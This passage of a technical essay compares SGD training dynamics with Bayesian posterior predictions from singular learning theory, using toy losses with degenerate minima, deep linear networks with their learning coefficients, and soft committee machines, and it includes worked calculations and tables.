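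| Expected loss, less the constant | λ of the less degenerate solutions | λ of the most degenerate solution | Growth of the posterior odds | What SGD does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w+w0)²(w−w0)⁴ | 1/2 at −w0 | 1/4 at w0 | n^(1/4) | Leaves −w0 for w0 |
| (w−w0)⁶(w+w0)⁴ | 1/4 at −w0 | 1/6 at w0 | n^(1/12) | Stays at −w0 |
| (w1²+w2²)²w1² | 1/2 on the line | 1/3 at the origin | n^(1/6) | Drifts towards the origin |
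| (w1²+w2²)²w1⁴ | 1/4 on the line | 1/4 at the origin, with m = 2 | log n | Sticks on the line |

### Leaving a sharp valley

The first loss has an ordinary minimum at −w0 and a flatter, degenerate minimum at w0. A simulation with w0 = 1.8 used 10,000 runs of 500 steps each, started at random points between the two minima. Almost all the runs that began in the valley around −w0 soon moved to the degenerate minimum, and the fraction still in that valley fell exponentially with time.

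The posterior also favors w0, where the runs end. With a flat prior, the region around w0 has about 19 times as much probability as the region around −w0 at n = 100, and about 59 times as much at n = 10,000. But the posterior never switches from favoring −w0 to favoring w0, because the degenerate valley around w0 occupies two-thirds of the interval between the minima, so a flat prior on that interval already favors it. The runs thus make a dynamical transition with no Bayesian antecedent, unless one picks a prior that favors −w0. This is a small counterexample to the antecedent claim, in a model built to have two minima of equal loss.

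The runs also escape differently from a noisy particle crossing a barrier. Under the Eyring–Kramers law, which *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) applies to SGD, the escape rate (the fraction of runs that leave a valley per unit of time) falls exponentially with barrier height. Kinetic trapping occurs when a barrier, for example, makes the way out slow or blocks it, so a run stays in a phase that the posterior no longer favors.

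In the first model, the barrier at w = −0.6 has a height of about 48. Even with noise strong enough to imply an equivalent sample size of 10, the law predicts a slowdown by a factor of about e²⁴⁰ (the exponent is 10 × 48/2 because the log-likelihood contains half the squared error). Yet the runs left within a few hundred steps.

Runs probably escape because the learning rate is too large for the valley. The curvature at −w0 is 32w0⁴, or 336 when w0 = 1.8. Each step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum by 1 − 0.01 × 336 = −2.36, so the run overshoots to the other side and lands more than twice as far away. After a few steps it can jump the barrier without climbing it. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.006 here. In the simulations, runs escaped above a learning rate of about 0.007. Escapes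 also required w0 above about 1.6, and the same formula at a learning rate of 0.01 gives 1.58. (If the code used half the squared error, the predictions would be 0.012 and 1.88, which fit worse.) The valley isn't exactly quadratic, so just above the threshold the oscillation can stay inside it, and a run still needs an unusual batch to get out.

This reading also explains two findings that look odd under the Eyring–Kramers law. Moving the minima further apart made escape easier, even though it raises the barrier, because it also makes the valley sharper. Batch size had only a small effect because the stability threshold changes only slightly with it. For typical displacements to shrink, the product of learning rate and curvature must stay below 2/(1 + 2/B), which is 1.82 for batches of 20 and 1.96 for batches of 100.

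Research on larger models also suggests that barrier heights alone don't determine SGD's escape times. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, studied networks that can fit their training data perfectly, where the noise is proportional to the loss and strongest in sharp directions. They proved that SGD can settle only at minima where the overall size of the Hessian is at most about √B/η, and that it leaves sharper ones exponentially fast. For a single parameter with B = 20 and η = 0.01, this limit would be about 450, so the toy model's step-size limit of 200 is stricter. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, found that escape depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the losses at the barrier and the minimum, rather than on their difference. In the toy model, this replaces a barrier of 48 with one of about 3.9.

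*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that the finite step size matters even when SGD is modeled as a noisy particle. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the escape rate unchanged in the continuous-time theory, but with discrete steps it raises the rate of escape from a sharp minimum.

SGD and the posterior reach the same valley for different reasons. The posterior's preference depends on λ, while SGD's instability in the bowl depends on curvature. A bowl with curvature 1 would also have λ = 1/2, like the bowl with curvature 336, but SGD at this learning rate would stay in it.

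### Staying in a degenerate valley

In the second model both minima are degenerate, and the posterior puts more mass near w0 because λ is 1/6 there and 1/4 at −w0. Runs that began in the valley around −w0 stayed there for the whole simulation, with or without momentum.

The gradient for a single example is 2Q′(w)·x·(Q(w)x − y), so both the gradient and its noise are proportional to Q′(w). At a nondegenerate minimum, Q crosses zero with a nonzero slope, and the noise persists. At a degenerate minimum, Q touches zero without crossing it, so Q′ vanishes and every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero. There is also no curvature there to make the steps unstable.

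Near such a minimum, the size of the noise is proportional to the run's distance u from the bottom, so each step multiplies u by a random factor close to 1. When these factors average 1, u typically shrinks, because a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves it 1% lower. The noise therefore tends to move the run closer to the minimum instead of helping it escape. With w0 = 1 and the standard settings, the typical distance halves about every 270 steps.

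This is a clear case of kinetic trapping, but "prefers the most degenerate solution" overstates how strongly the posterior favors w0, because the odds grow only as n^(1/12). With w0 = 1 and a flat prior, the region around w0 is about 3.5 times as probable as the region around −w0 at n = 5,000, and 5.4 times as probable at a million. It would need about 10²¹ examples to hold 99% of the probability. Runs that start uniformly between the minima and roll downhill in small steps would split 60 to 40 in favor of w0, while the posterior at n = 5,000 splits 78 to 22. The two disagree, but even a sampler that moved freely between the minima would spend more than a fifth of its time near −w0.

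### Moving along a line of solutions

The two-parameter losses have no barrier because their solutions form a continuous line through the origin. The losses differ in whether SGD can move along this line.

On (w1² + w2²)²w1², 1,000 runs started at random points along the line w1 = 0 and took 5,000 steps. They moved slowly towards the origin, the most degenerate point, without reaching it, even though the expected gradient is zero everywhere on the line. Batch noise in the w1 direction pushes a run off the line, where the loss decreases along w2 towards the origin. The run zigzags across the line and moves slightly closer to the origin on each swing.

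Near the line, the curvature in w1 is 2w2⁴ and the noise variance in that direction is 4w2⁴/B. The factors of w2⁴ cancel, so the variance of w1 settles at η/B = 0.0005 regardless of w2. The average change in w2 per step is then −4η²w2³/B. A run that starts at w2 = 1 is at about 0.91 after 5,000 steps and needs about 75,000 to reach 0.5. Because the drift is proportional to w2³, it slows as the run approaches w2 = 0.

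The posterior also moves toward the origin slowly. If w2 ranges from −1 to 1 under a flat prior, about 17% of the posterior lies beyond |w2| = 0.5 at n = 5,000, and about 6.5% at n = 1,000,000. SGD moves in the same direction, but comparing their timing isn't very informative, because SGD's drift depends on the square of the learning rate and the posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate.

On (w1² + w2²)²w1⁴, runs that started on the line w1 = 0 had not moved after 5,000 steps, because every batch gradient there is exactly zero. Runs that started elsewhere moved towards the line and stopped there.

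This model is weak evidence that SGD fails to find a more singular solution that the posterior prefers. The learning coefficients tie at 1/4, and the preference comes only from the multiplicity, which adds a factor of log n. About 36% of the posterior still lies beyond |w2| = 0.5 at n = 5,000, and about 27% at a million. The stuck runs are spread out, with half of them beyond 0.5, which is not that far off. The third model is better for testing real agreement and the second for testing real disagreement, since the coefficients differ within each.

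### Uniform noise on the same valleys

If vanishing noise causes the sticking, noise of the same strength everywhere should remove it. Larsson's paper studies this case. It follows a particle that descends a nonnegative loss V while Brownian motion shakes it equally in all directions,

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

and asks what happens to a particle that starts on the set of zeros of V as β becomes large. SGLD fits this description, with β playing the role of one over the learning rate.

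The paper's worked example is V = x1^(2k1) · x2^(2k2), whose zeros are the two coordinate axes. Suppose the particle starts on the x1-axis away from the origin.

1. A large β keeps the particle close to the axis, so x2 is small and fluctuates fast, while x1 changes slowly.
2. Treat x1 as frozen. The fast motion in x2 settles into its own steady state, in which the average of βV is 1/(2k2), whatever the value of x1.
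3. The force on x1 is −β∂V/∂x1 = −2k1·βV/x1. Replacing βV by its average gives a drift of −(k1/k2)/x1.

The particle therefore does a random walk along the axis, with a pull towards the origin that grows without limit as it gets closer. If k1 > k2, the particle reaches the origin, moves onto the x2-axis and stays on it. That axis has λ = 1/(2k1), which is lower than the 1/(2k2) of the axis it left. If k1 = k2, the two axes have the same λ, the origin has multiplicity 2, and the particle stops at the origin.

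The same calculation covers the two lines of solutions above. For (w1² + w2²)²w1², the pull along the line is −2/w2. Under uniform noise as strong as SGD's at w2 = 1, a particle starting there would take roughly 45,000 steps on average to come within 0.3 of the origin, while SGD needs about 250,000. Under uniform noise, the particle's zigzags across the line widen as the valley flattens near the origin, which strengthens the pull. SGD also zigzags, but its noise shrinks with the curvature, so the zigzags don't widen.

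For (w1² + w2²)²w1⁴, where SGD sticks, the drift is −1/w2 and the particle reaches the origin and stays there. On an unbounded line, its squared distance from the origin remains constant on average, so a typical particle arrives in reasonable time, but a few wander far away first and may take very long to arrive.

The general theorem sorts the zeros of any real-analytic V into layers, each with its own λ and m. For each layer, Larsson proves that the particle's Dirichlet form, an integral that determines how a random process moves, converges after rescaling to that of a process that moves within the layer. This limiting process can leave the layer only by reaching a more singular one or by leaving the region under study. That suggests a particle moves to more and more singular layers and ends in the most singular one it can reach by a continuous path through the zeros.

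The last clause is an important restriction because the zeros in the one-parameter models are two isolated points. A particle that starts at −w0 therefore stays there in the limit, as SGD does in the second model. Uniform noise keeps the particle from getting stuck along a line, but it does not remove the barrier between separate valleys.

Larsson proves that the Dirichlet forms converge but leaves open whether the particle's paths do, and doesn't rigorously join the separate layers into one process. The method needs a real-analytic loss, which excludes networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. It also needs uniform noise, so it doesn't cover noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, which Larsson singles out as a case of particular interest. The toy models are close to that case, since the covariance of their batch noise at a minimum is 2/B = 1/10 times the Hessian. The theorem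 concerns a small learning rate on the loss of one fixed dataset, whereas singular learning theory concerns a growing dataset and the expected loss. Connecting the two is still an open problem.

### Is there a mechanism that draws SGD to singular points?

Skeptics of singular learning theory often accept that the posterior concentrates around singular points but ask why SGD would go there. They say that SGD may well prefer broad valleys, but that this is an older idea. In their view, the theory's distinctive prediction is about the points where several valleys meet, and the Bayesian theory doesn't explain how a training run would find those points.

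One informal reply is that late training resembles a random walk on crossing lines. On a grid, a crossing point has four neighbours instead of two, so the walker spends twice as long there as at any other point. This effect is real but far too weak, since on two loops of 100 points each that share one point, the walker is at the crossing only 1% of the time.

The analysis of uniform noise answers the objection much better, because the valley widens towards the crossing and the widening creates a force in that direction. For SGLD, the objection therefore fails wherever a connected path of solutions leads to the singular point, at least if the paths behave as the convergence of Dirichlet forms suggests. For SGD, the answer depends on the noise, since the third model has a slow mechanism for moving towards the singular point and the fourth has none.

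Hennick and De Baerdemacker offer a different mechanism, in which runs stay longer in low-λ regions because those regions have more volume. For small regions, they find that the time to pass through is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the tolerated loss. With ε = 0.001 and all else equal, a run would stay about 5.6 times as long in a region with λ = 1/4 as in one with λ = 1/2. But the result assumes that diffusion is equally fast in all degenerate directions, and the toy models violate this assumption because their noise goes to zero along exactly those directions.

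*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) raises a more practical doubt. It objects mainly that large networks never get close to a minimum, so arguments about tiny neighbourhoods of one don't apply. It suggests defining degeneracy at the level of the noise. The learning rate and batch size set a floor on the loss, and the optimizer can't distinguish parameters whose losses differ by less than this floor, even if they compute different functions. Most of the theory's conclusions might then carry over to ordinary training. This seems a sensible way to fit the theory to real training runs, but the essay treats the noise as Gaussian with one overall strength. The fourth model has no noise on the line, so a run there can't explore these indistinguishable parameters.

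Experiments are needed to determine which of these toy models a large network resembles. Chaudhari and Soatto's classifiers had gradient noise in at most 2% of directions, but that alone doesn't mean that SGD gets stuck. The third model also has noise in only one of its two directions, and its runs still move along the flat direction because the curvature in the noisy direction changes along it. To find out whether a trained network can drift in the same way, one would have to measure how the curvature in its few sharp directions varies along its many flat ones.

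## Deep linear networks

A model whose solutions are all equally good can't show a loss that falls in stages. Deep linear networks can, and mathematicians have exact formulas for both sides of the comparison, the path of gradient descent and the learning coefficients. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn,

f(x) = W_L ··· W_2 W_1 x.

A deep linear network computes a linear function however many layers it has, so a single matrix could compute the same function. But training adjusts each layer's weight matrix separately, and the loss as a function of these matrices has many saddle points.

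### Learning one mode

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics of two weight matrices under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no batch noise. It assumes whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The correlations between inputs and outputs then contain everything the network can learn. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength given by its singular value s.

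The solution for one mode takes four steps.

1. Choose starting weights that give each mode its own direction among the hidden units. The modes then never interact, and two numbers describe each of them: a, the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output pattern.
2. Gradient flow on the error (s − ab)²/2 gives τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab), where τ is one over the learning rate.
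3. The difference a² − b² never changes, so weights that start very small are almost equal by the time they matter. With a = b, the product u = ab follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).
4. Integrating gives the time to get from u₀ to u: t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

The formula explains the plateau. At first u grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, but it starts so small that the loss barely changes. The mode reaches half its final strength at about (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀), so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. For example, with τ = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, modes of strength 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 reach half strength at times 16.1, 30.5 and 57.6. These times are in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 3.6, which approaches 1 : 2 : 4 as the starting weights shrink.

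Saxe and colleagues found that the formula, which assumes special starting weights, is also a reasonable approximation for linear networks that start from small random weights, and even for a network with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer on the same task. They expect its accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### From saddle to saddle

In a two-matrix network, weights that fit some of the modes exactly and leave the rest at zero form a critical point. All of these points are saddles except the one with as many of the strongest modes as the hidden layer can hold. So every local minimum is global, and a run can't get trapped behind a barrier as in the one-parameter models, though it can be slow to leave a saddle.

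*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged et al., 2021) studies how learning in stages depends on the size of the starting weights. The weights are drawn at random with variance w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers. When w is large and γ is below 1, the starting point is very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and the loss falls without plateaus. When γ is above 1, the starting point is close to the saddle at the origin and far from any minimum, and plateaus get longer as the network gets wider. Whether the same network learns the same data in stages therefore depends on the scale of its starting weights, which enters the large-n free energy comparison only through the prior.

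For vanishingly small starting weights, Jacot and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow passes near a sequence of saddles, with the rank of the product matrix rising at each one. Between saddles, the network behaves like a much narrower one, with one hidden unit per layer at first, then two, and so on. They proved only the first step, from the origin to a rank-one saddle, assuming the strongest mode is unique. Their proof covers almost every random start for networks with up to three weight matrices, and at least half of random starts for deeper networks. Later steps are harder to prove because a run might approach the next saddle along an unfavorable direction, and because in deeper networks the loss has a more complicated shape around the later saddles than around the origin.

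*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but describes the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) now gives a full proof for two weight matrices under restrictive conditions. It assumes whitened inputs, an output matrix that starts at zero, and an input matrix that starts with orthogonal columns whose small size is set by a number ρ. By time c · log(1/ρ), the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c), provided it has enough hidden units. Modes of strength 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 correspond to c = 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which are again in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4.

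Martin and colleagues also show that the network's directions line up with those of the target while the loss is still at its initial value, within a time that doesn't grow as ρ shrinks. When the input, hidden and output dimensions all grow together, the separate jumps merge into a continuous progression from the strongest modes to the weakest, and the plateaus disappear. This supports Murfet's guess about why the loss curves of large models look smooth.

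Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. They prove that along the fastest escape from the saddle at the origin, the deeper layers' weight matrices have approximately rank one, and they give a dataset for which the first matrix has rank two. The guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. Its upper bound on the share of a layer's squared singular values outside the largest one falls below 100% only from about layer 81c² on, where c is a constant that depends on the data. Their proofs cover only the first escape, but they conjecture that the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which one can route the network's function, rises at later saddles.

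Batch noise doesn't seem to change the order of the stages. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models SGD with noise that depends on the current weights and, in the cases it can solve, reduces the process to one equation per mode. The network still learns modes from strongest to weakest, but each takes longer. The noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, then shrinks. At the end of training, each mode settles at a single value if the labels are noiseless. With noisy labels, each mode approximately follows a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises, as in a tempered posterior. Experiments without the simplifying assumptions gave qualitatively the same results.

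### Learning coefficients by rank

Statisticians know the two-matrix network as reduced rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024. *From Global to Local* restates Aoyagi's general formula, which makes deep linear networks useful as a benchmark for samplers. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) adds bias terms.

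For a network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs, the formula for a target of rank r reduces to

λ(r) = r(8 − r)/2 + 3(4 − r)²/8, plus 1/8 if r is odd.

The 4 × 4 matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(8 − r), and fixing a point in that set adds 1/2 to λ per dimension. The second term comes from the remaining (4 − r)² directions, in which the product must stay at zero. Each of these would add 1/2 in a model with a single matrix, but adds only 3/8 here because two small factors have a very small product, so many parameter settings keep the product near zero.

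| Rank r of the target | λ | Multiplicity m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

The network has 32 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 16. λ rises more slowly at higher ranks, and the last increase in rank leaves it unchanged. By contrast, *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) tabulates a network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units and 5 outputs, where λ rises by 1 with each increase in rank, from 4.5 to 7.5.

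The table lists the lowest λ at each rank, but other weights that compute the same function can have a higher λ. For instance, if the second matrix is zero and the first is invertible, the network outputs zero, but λ is 8 instead of 6, because all 16 entries of the second matrix have to stay near zero. According to a theorem restated in *From Global to Local*, for layers of equal width the most degenerate weights are those in which every layer has the same rank as the product. The saddles in the conjecture of Jacot and colleagues have this form, since each is a narrow network padded with zeros. So a run that starts from small weights should pass close to the most degenerate weights for each low-rank function, which is where the posterior would also concentrate if that function were the target. Assuming the conjecture, this is good evidence for the shared-landscape claim.

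### Three modes in a 4-4-4 network

With formulas for both sides, one can compare the two orders of events directly. The calculation below is original, not a published result.

As an example, we use the 4-4-4 network with whitened inputs, output noise of variance 1, and a target with singular values 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Learning a mode of strength s lowers the expected loss by s²/2. The critical sample size for each mode solves n · s²/2 = Δλ · log n, where Δλ is the rise in λ from the table. For training, we assume that u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and that SGD draws fresh batches of 20 with a learning rate of 0.01, and we ignore the batch noise.

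| Mode | Fall in loss | Δλ | Critical sample size | Time to half strength | Examples SGD has used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 1 | 49 | 16.1 | 32,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 120 | 30.5 | 61,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 647 | 57.6 | 115,000 |

SGD learns the modes in the same order as the Bayesian transitions, but with different spacing. The critical sample sizes are in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 13, compared with roughly 1 : 2 : 4 for the learning times, because the critical sample size depends on 1/s² and the learning time on 1/s. No fixed conversion factor between training time and sample size would remove this difference, since SGD has used about 670 times the critical sample size when it learns the first mode, 510 times for the second and 180 times for the third.

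The gap is wider in deeper networks. With three weight matrices instead of two, Aoyagi's formula gives learning coefficients of 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8 and 8 for ranks 0 to 4. This raises the second critical sample size from 120 to about 280 and doesn't change the other two. The learning times for small starting weights are still proportional to 1/s.

It is also unsurprising that the modes appear in the same order in both processes, because with whitened inputs, a stronger mode both grows faster and lowers the loss more.

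### Using the free energy formula at a saddle

The calculation has a serious weakness, because every solution with too low a rank is a saddle, where the learning coefficient λ is not meaningful. The table gives λ for a target of rank r, but the example uses those values for rank-r approximations to a target of rank 3.

There is a reasonable argument for doing this anyway. When there are too few examples to detect a weak mode, the data look much as they would if the mode did not exist, so the posterior should behave as it does for a target of lower rank. But the mode is no longer undetectable at the critical sample size. With n examples, the standard error of an estimated coefficient is about 1/√n, so the modes are 2.8, 2.2 and 2.5 standard errors from zero when their reversals occur. The regions with and without the mode overlap, so the change is better pictured as a gradual shift in the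 posterior than as a jump between separate regions.

The terms that the calculation omits also have sizable effects. The free energy contains −(m − 1) log log n, which favors solutions of rank 1 and 3 because their multiplicity is 2. Including this term moves the first reversal from 49 to 26. It also removes the rank-2 stage, since the posterior goes straight from rank 1 to rank 3 at n ≈ 215, around which the three ranks have almost equal posterior probability. Gradient flow still passes near the rank-2 saddle. The unknown constants could easily have effects this large.

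The antecedent claim is most delicate for a fourth mode, say of strength 0.05. Since λ is 8 for both rank 3 and rank 4, the leading terms favor the full solution at every sample size and produce no Bayesian transition between the two ranks. Only the log log n term produces one, at n ≈ 1,600. Yet a training run stays near the rank-3 saddle for a long time, and the fourth mode reaches half strength at time 108. This dynamical transition is clear, but its Bayesian antecedent depends on the smallest term in the formula.

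### Posterior estimates across sample sizes

One could settle these doubts by sampling the posterior of one linear network at a series of sample sizes and recording the rank of the product of its weight matrices. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest work is statistical research on choosing the rank of a regression.

The usual tool for choosing the rank is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts half the model's dimension times log n from the best log-likelihood. This penalty is too large when a model can fit the data with less than its full rank. Replacing half the dimension with λ would correct it, but λ depends on the true rank, which is what one is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's sBIC avoids this problem by averaging over the possible true ranks, weighting each by its plausibility given the data.

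They tested sBIC on simulated regressions with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and a true rank of 5, with singular values from 1.2 down to 0.4. At n = 300, sBIC chose rank 5 in the vast majority of 200 simulations, while the ordinary BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. At n = 1,000, both almost always chose rank 5.

The free energy calculation accounts for this fairly well. Going from rank 4 to rank 5 lowers the loss by 0.08. BIC's penalty for that step is 8 log n, which predicts the reversal at n ≈ 650. With the learning coefficients for data that still look like rank 4, the penalty is 3 log n and the predicted reversal is at about n = 200. The simulations at n = 300 fall between the two. This gives some reassurance that learning coefficients, used in the same heuristic way as above, give roughly the right sample sizes. However, sBIC has the coefficients built in, so its success doesn't show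 what an actual posterior does.

Drton and Plummer sampled a tempered posterior, with inverse temperature 1/log n, to compute a third criterion, Watanabe's WBIC. They ran 10,000 sampling steps after a burn-in of 1,000. The chosen ranks varied more than with sBIC, and they think tuning the prior could improve this. The prior can matter a lot at these sample sizes. For factor analysis, a related linear model, they quote posterior probabilities for 143 observations of exchange rates under two slightly different priors. One prior gives 0.88 to two factors and 0.12 to three, and the other gives 0.98 and 0.02. Changing the prior shifts the difference in free energy between two and three factors by about 1.9, as much as the log log n terms that rearranged the stages in the 4-4-4 example.

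None of this work follows a network through training. It compares separate models, each with its own limit on the rank. A hypothesis about the phases of one network has to be based on that network's posterior, which divides its probability among all the ranks.

### A case where the order reverses

The two processes differ in a way that does not appear when the inputs are whitened. A second original calculation shows this difference using inputs that are uncorrelated but have different variances. Mode A has input variance 4 and target weight 0.25, and mode B has input variance 1 and target weight 0.8.

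The equations of Saxe and colleagues allow for general input correlations. For a mode with input variance v and target weight w, the equations are τ da/dt = vb(w − ab) and τ db/dt = va(w − ab), so small weights grow at a rate proportional to vw. This product is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so gradient descent learns A first. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, A reaches half strength at time 6.2 and B at 8.5. The two drops in the loss partly overlap, but smaller starting weights separate them further in time.

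Learning a mode lowers the loss by vw²/2, which is 0.125 for A and 0.32 for B. The possible stages in the 4-4-4 network are as follows.

| Modes learned | Remaining loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.445 | 6 |
| A only | 0.32 | 7 |
| B only | 0.125 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 7.5 |

The solutions with only A and only B have the same λ, and B has the lower loss, so the posterior favors B over A at every sample size. With output noise of variance 1, the first reversal would come at about n = 5, too small a sample for the formula to be meaningful. Raising the noise variance to 10 divides every loss difference in the log-likelihood by 10 but does not change the expected path of gradient descent on the squared error. The posterior then moves from neither mode to B at n ≈ 160, and from B to both at n ≈ 215. The log log n terms change these sample sizes, but with or without them the posterior never favors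 A alone.

Reversals like this also occur outside linear networks. Researchers who train networks on several kinds of input at once call the same effect "superficial modality preference". *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes a toy problem in which the network quickly learns the input that reduces the loss less, and derives a condition for this that depends only on the data's statistics.

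The example refutes the clock claim but not the antecedent claim. The run goes from neither mode to A, then from A to both. Each step has an antecedent, a sample size at which the posterior preference between the two solutions reverses, but the antecedents come in the opposite order to the steps. The preference reverses from A to both at n ≈ 65 and from neither to A at n ≈ 500, when the solution with both modes already holds most of the posterior. Inferring the order of the training stages from the critical sample sizes would therefore give the wrong order.

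The reversal also depends on the units of the inputs. Halving the input of mode A changes its variance to 1 and its target weight to 0.5. The network can still represent the same functions with the same losses and the same λ, so the posterior over these functions changes only through the effect of the prior. But the growth rate of A drops from 1 to 0.5, so gradient descent now learns B first.

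## Soft committee machines

A linear network learns its modes in an order that depends largely on their strengths. A soft committee machine instead has plateaus because the parts of its task are equally strong and nothing at the start of training determines which hidden unit will learn which part. Since the 1990s, physicists have analyzed this small nonlinear network both in training and in thermal equilibrium, so one can compare exact results for SGD with exact results for a posterior.

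A soft committee machine has N inputs, K hidden units and an output that adds up the hidden units with fixed weights,

σ(ξ) = g(J₁·ξ) + ... + g(J_K·ξ).

Training changes only the vectors J_i. The activation function g is usually erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve much like tanh. In the student–teacher setup, the student learns from random Gaussian inputs labeled by a teacher, a second network of the same kind with M hidden units and fixed vectors B_n. Unless noted otherwise, K = M, the labels are noiseless, and the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

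With Gaussian inputs, the expected error depends on the weights only through the overlaps between weight vectors, R_in = J_i·B_n and Q_ik = J_i·J_k. Physicists call such quantities order parameters. For K = 3, 15 order parameters replace the 3N weights. A student is unspecialized if each of its units overlaps equally with every teacher unit, and specialized if each unit has a large overlap with a different teacher unit.

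### The symmetric plateau

In online learning, each step uses one fresh example. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, credit Biehl and Schwarze with starting the analysis of this case in 1995. The fullest early account is Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, which uses steps of size η/N. When N is large, the randomness of individual examples averages out, and the overlaps follow deterministic equations in time t, where t is the number of examples used so far divided by N.

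Saad and Solla solved the equations for K = M = 3 and η = 0.1. The error soon reaches a plateau on which all three student units have nearly the same overlap with all three teacher units. It stays there for a long time, then falls to zero as the units specialize.

The units behave alike because they all receive the same strongest signal. Every unit can reduce the error by moving towards the sum of the teacher's vectors, so they all do. Once they get there, only differences between the units can reduce the error further, and the force that increases a difference is proportional to the difference itself. If the units were exactly alike, they would stay alike forever. The plateau is therefore near a saddle point. For small η, every student vector there equals R*(B₁ + ... + B_K), with

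R* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)) and Q* = 1/(2K − 1).

For K = 3, R* is 0.258, Q* is 0.2 and the error is 0.0203. At larger learning rates, each student vector also keeps a random component outside the space of the teacher's vectors, which raises the error on the plateau.

To find how a run escapes, Saad and Solla linearized the equations around the saddle. The growing perturbation raises a unit's overlap with one teacher unit by r and lowers its overlaps with the others by r/(K − 1). To first order this leaves the error unchanged, so the loss curve stays flat while specialization is already under way. The perturbation grows as exp(ηt/τ), where

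τ = (π/2K) √(2K − 1) (2K + 1)^(3/2),

which is 21.7 for K = 3 and approaches 2πK for large K. The time on the plateau is therefore inversely proportional to the learning rate. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) finds the same dependence for inputs whose variances follow a power law.

### Initial asymmetry and surplus units

Because the escape is exponential, the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the initial asymmetry. If the asymmetry starts at δ and must grow to about R*, the plateau lasts roughly (τ/η) ln(R*/δ). Saad and Solla started the overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². With η = 0.1, this rough formula gives t ≈ 5,700, or 1,900 examples per weight. For the same loss function and saddle, an initial asymmetry of 0.03, typical of random weights with about 1,000 inputs, gives t ≈ 470, or 160 examples per weight.

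A student can also have more hidden units than the teacher. If the student's output is the sum of its hidden units, the surplus units shrink to zero. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) rescales the output by 1/K so that all the units learn. With two teacher units and four student units, two student units end up sharing each teacher unit, and their overlaps with it add up to one.

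Adding surplus units lengthened the plateau in proportion to K but did not change its height. When Richert and colleagues increased the learning rate in proportion to K, the curves for different K collapsed onto one another. The plateau therefore lengthens because the 1/K factor in the output lowers the effective learning rate, not because the larger network has a harder saddle to escape.

### Specialization in equilibrium

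The equilibrium analysis replaces the training run with a Gibbs distribution over students,

exp(−β P ε_t) × (a uniform distribution over weights of fixed length),

where P is the number of examples, ε_t is the training error (half the mean squared error) and β is the inverse temperature. This is a tempered posterior for a model with output noise of variance 1.

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), worked out the case of high temperature, where β is small and P is large enough to compensate. The control parameter is α = βP/(NK), the effective number of examples per weight. The free energy per input dimension is

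f = αKε_g − s,

where ε_g is the expected error on new inputs and s, the entropy, is the log of the volume of weights with the given overlaps. As in the free energy formula for phases, a term for fit competes with a term for volume. But P grows in proportion to N here, so the volume term is proportional to the number of weights and has no log n. The theory is exact as N goes to infinity, which avoids the doubts about lower-order terms that arose for small linear networks.

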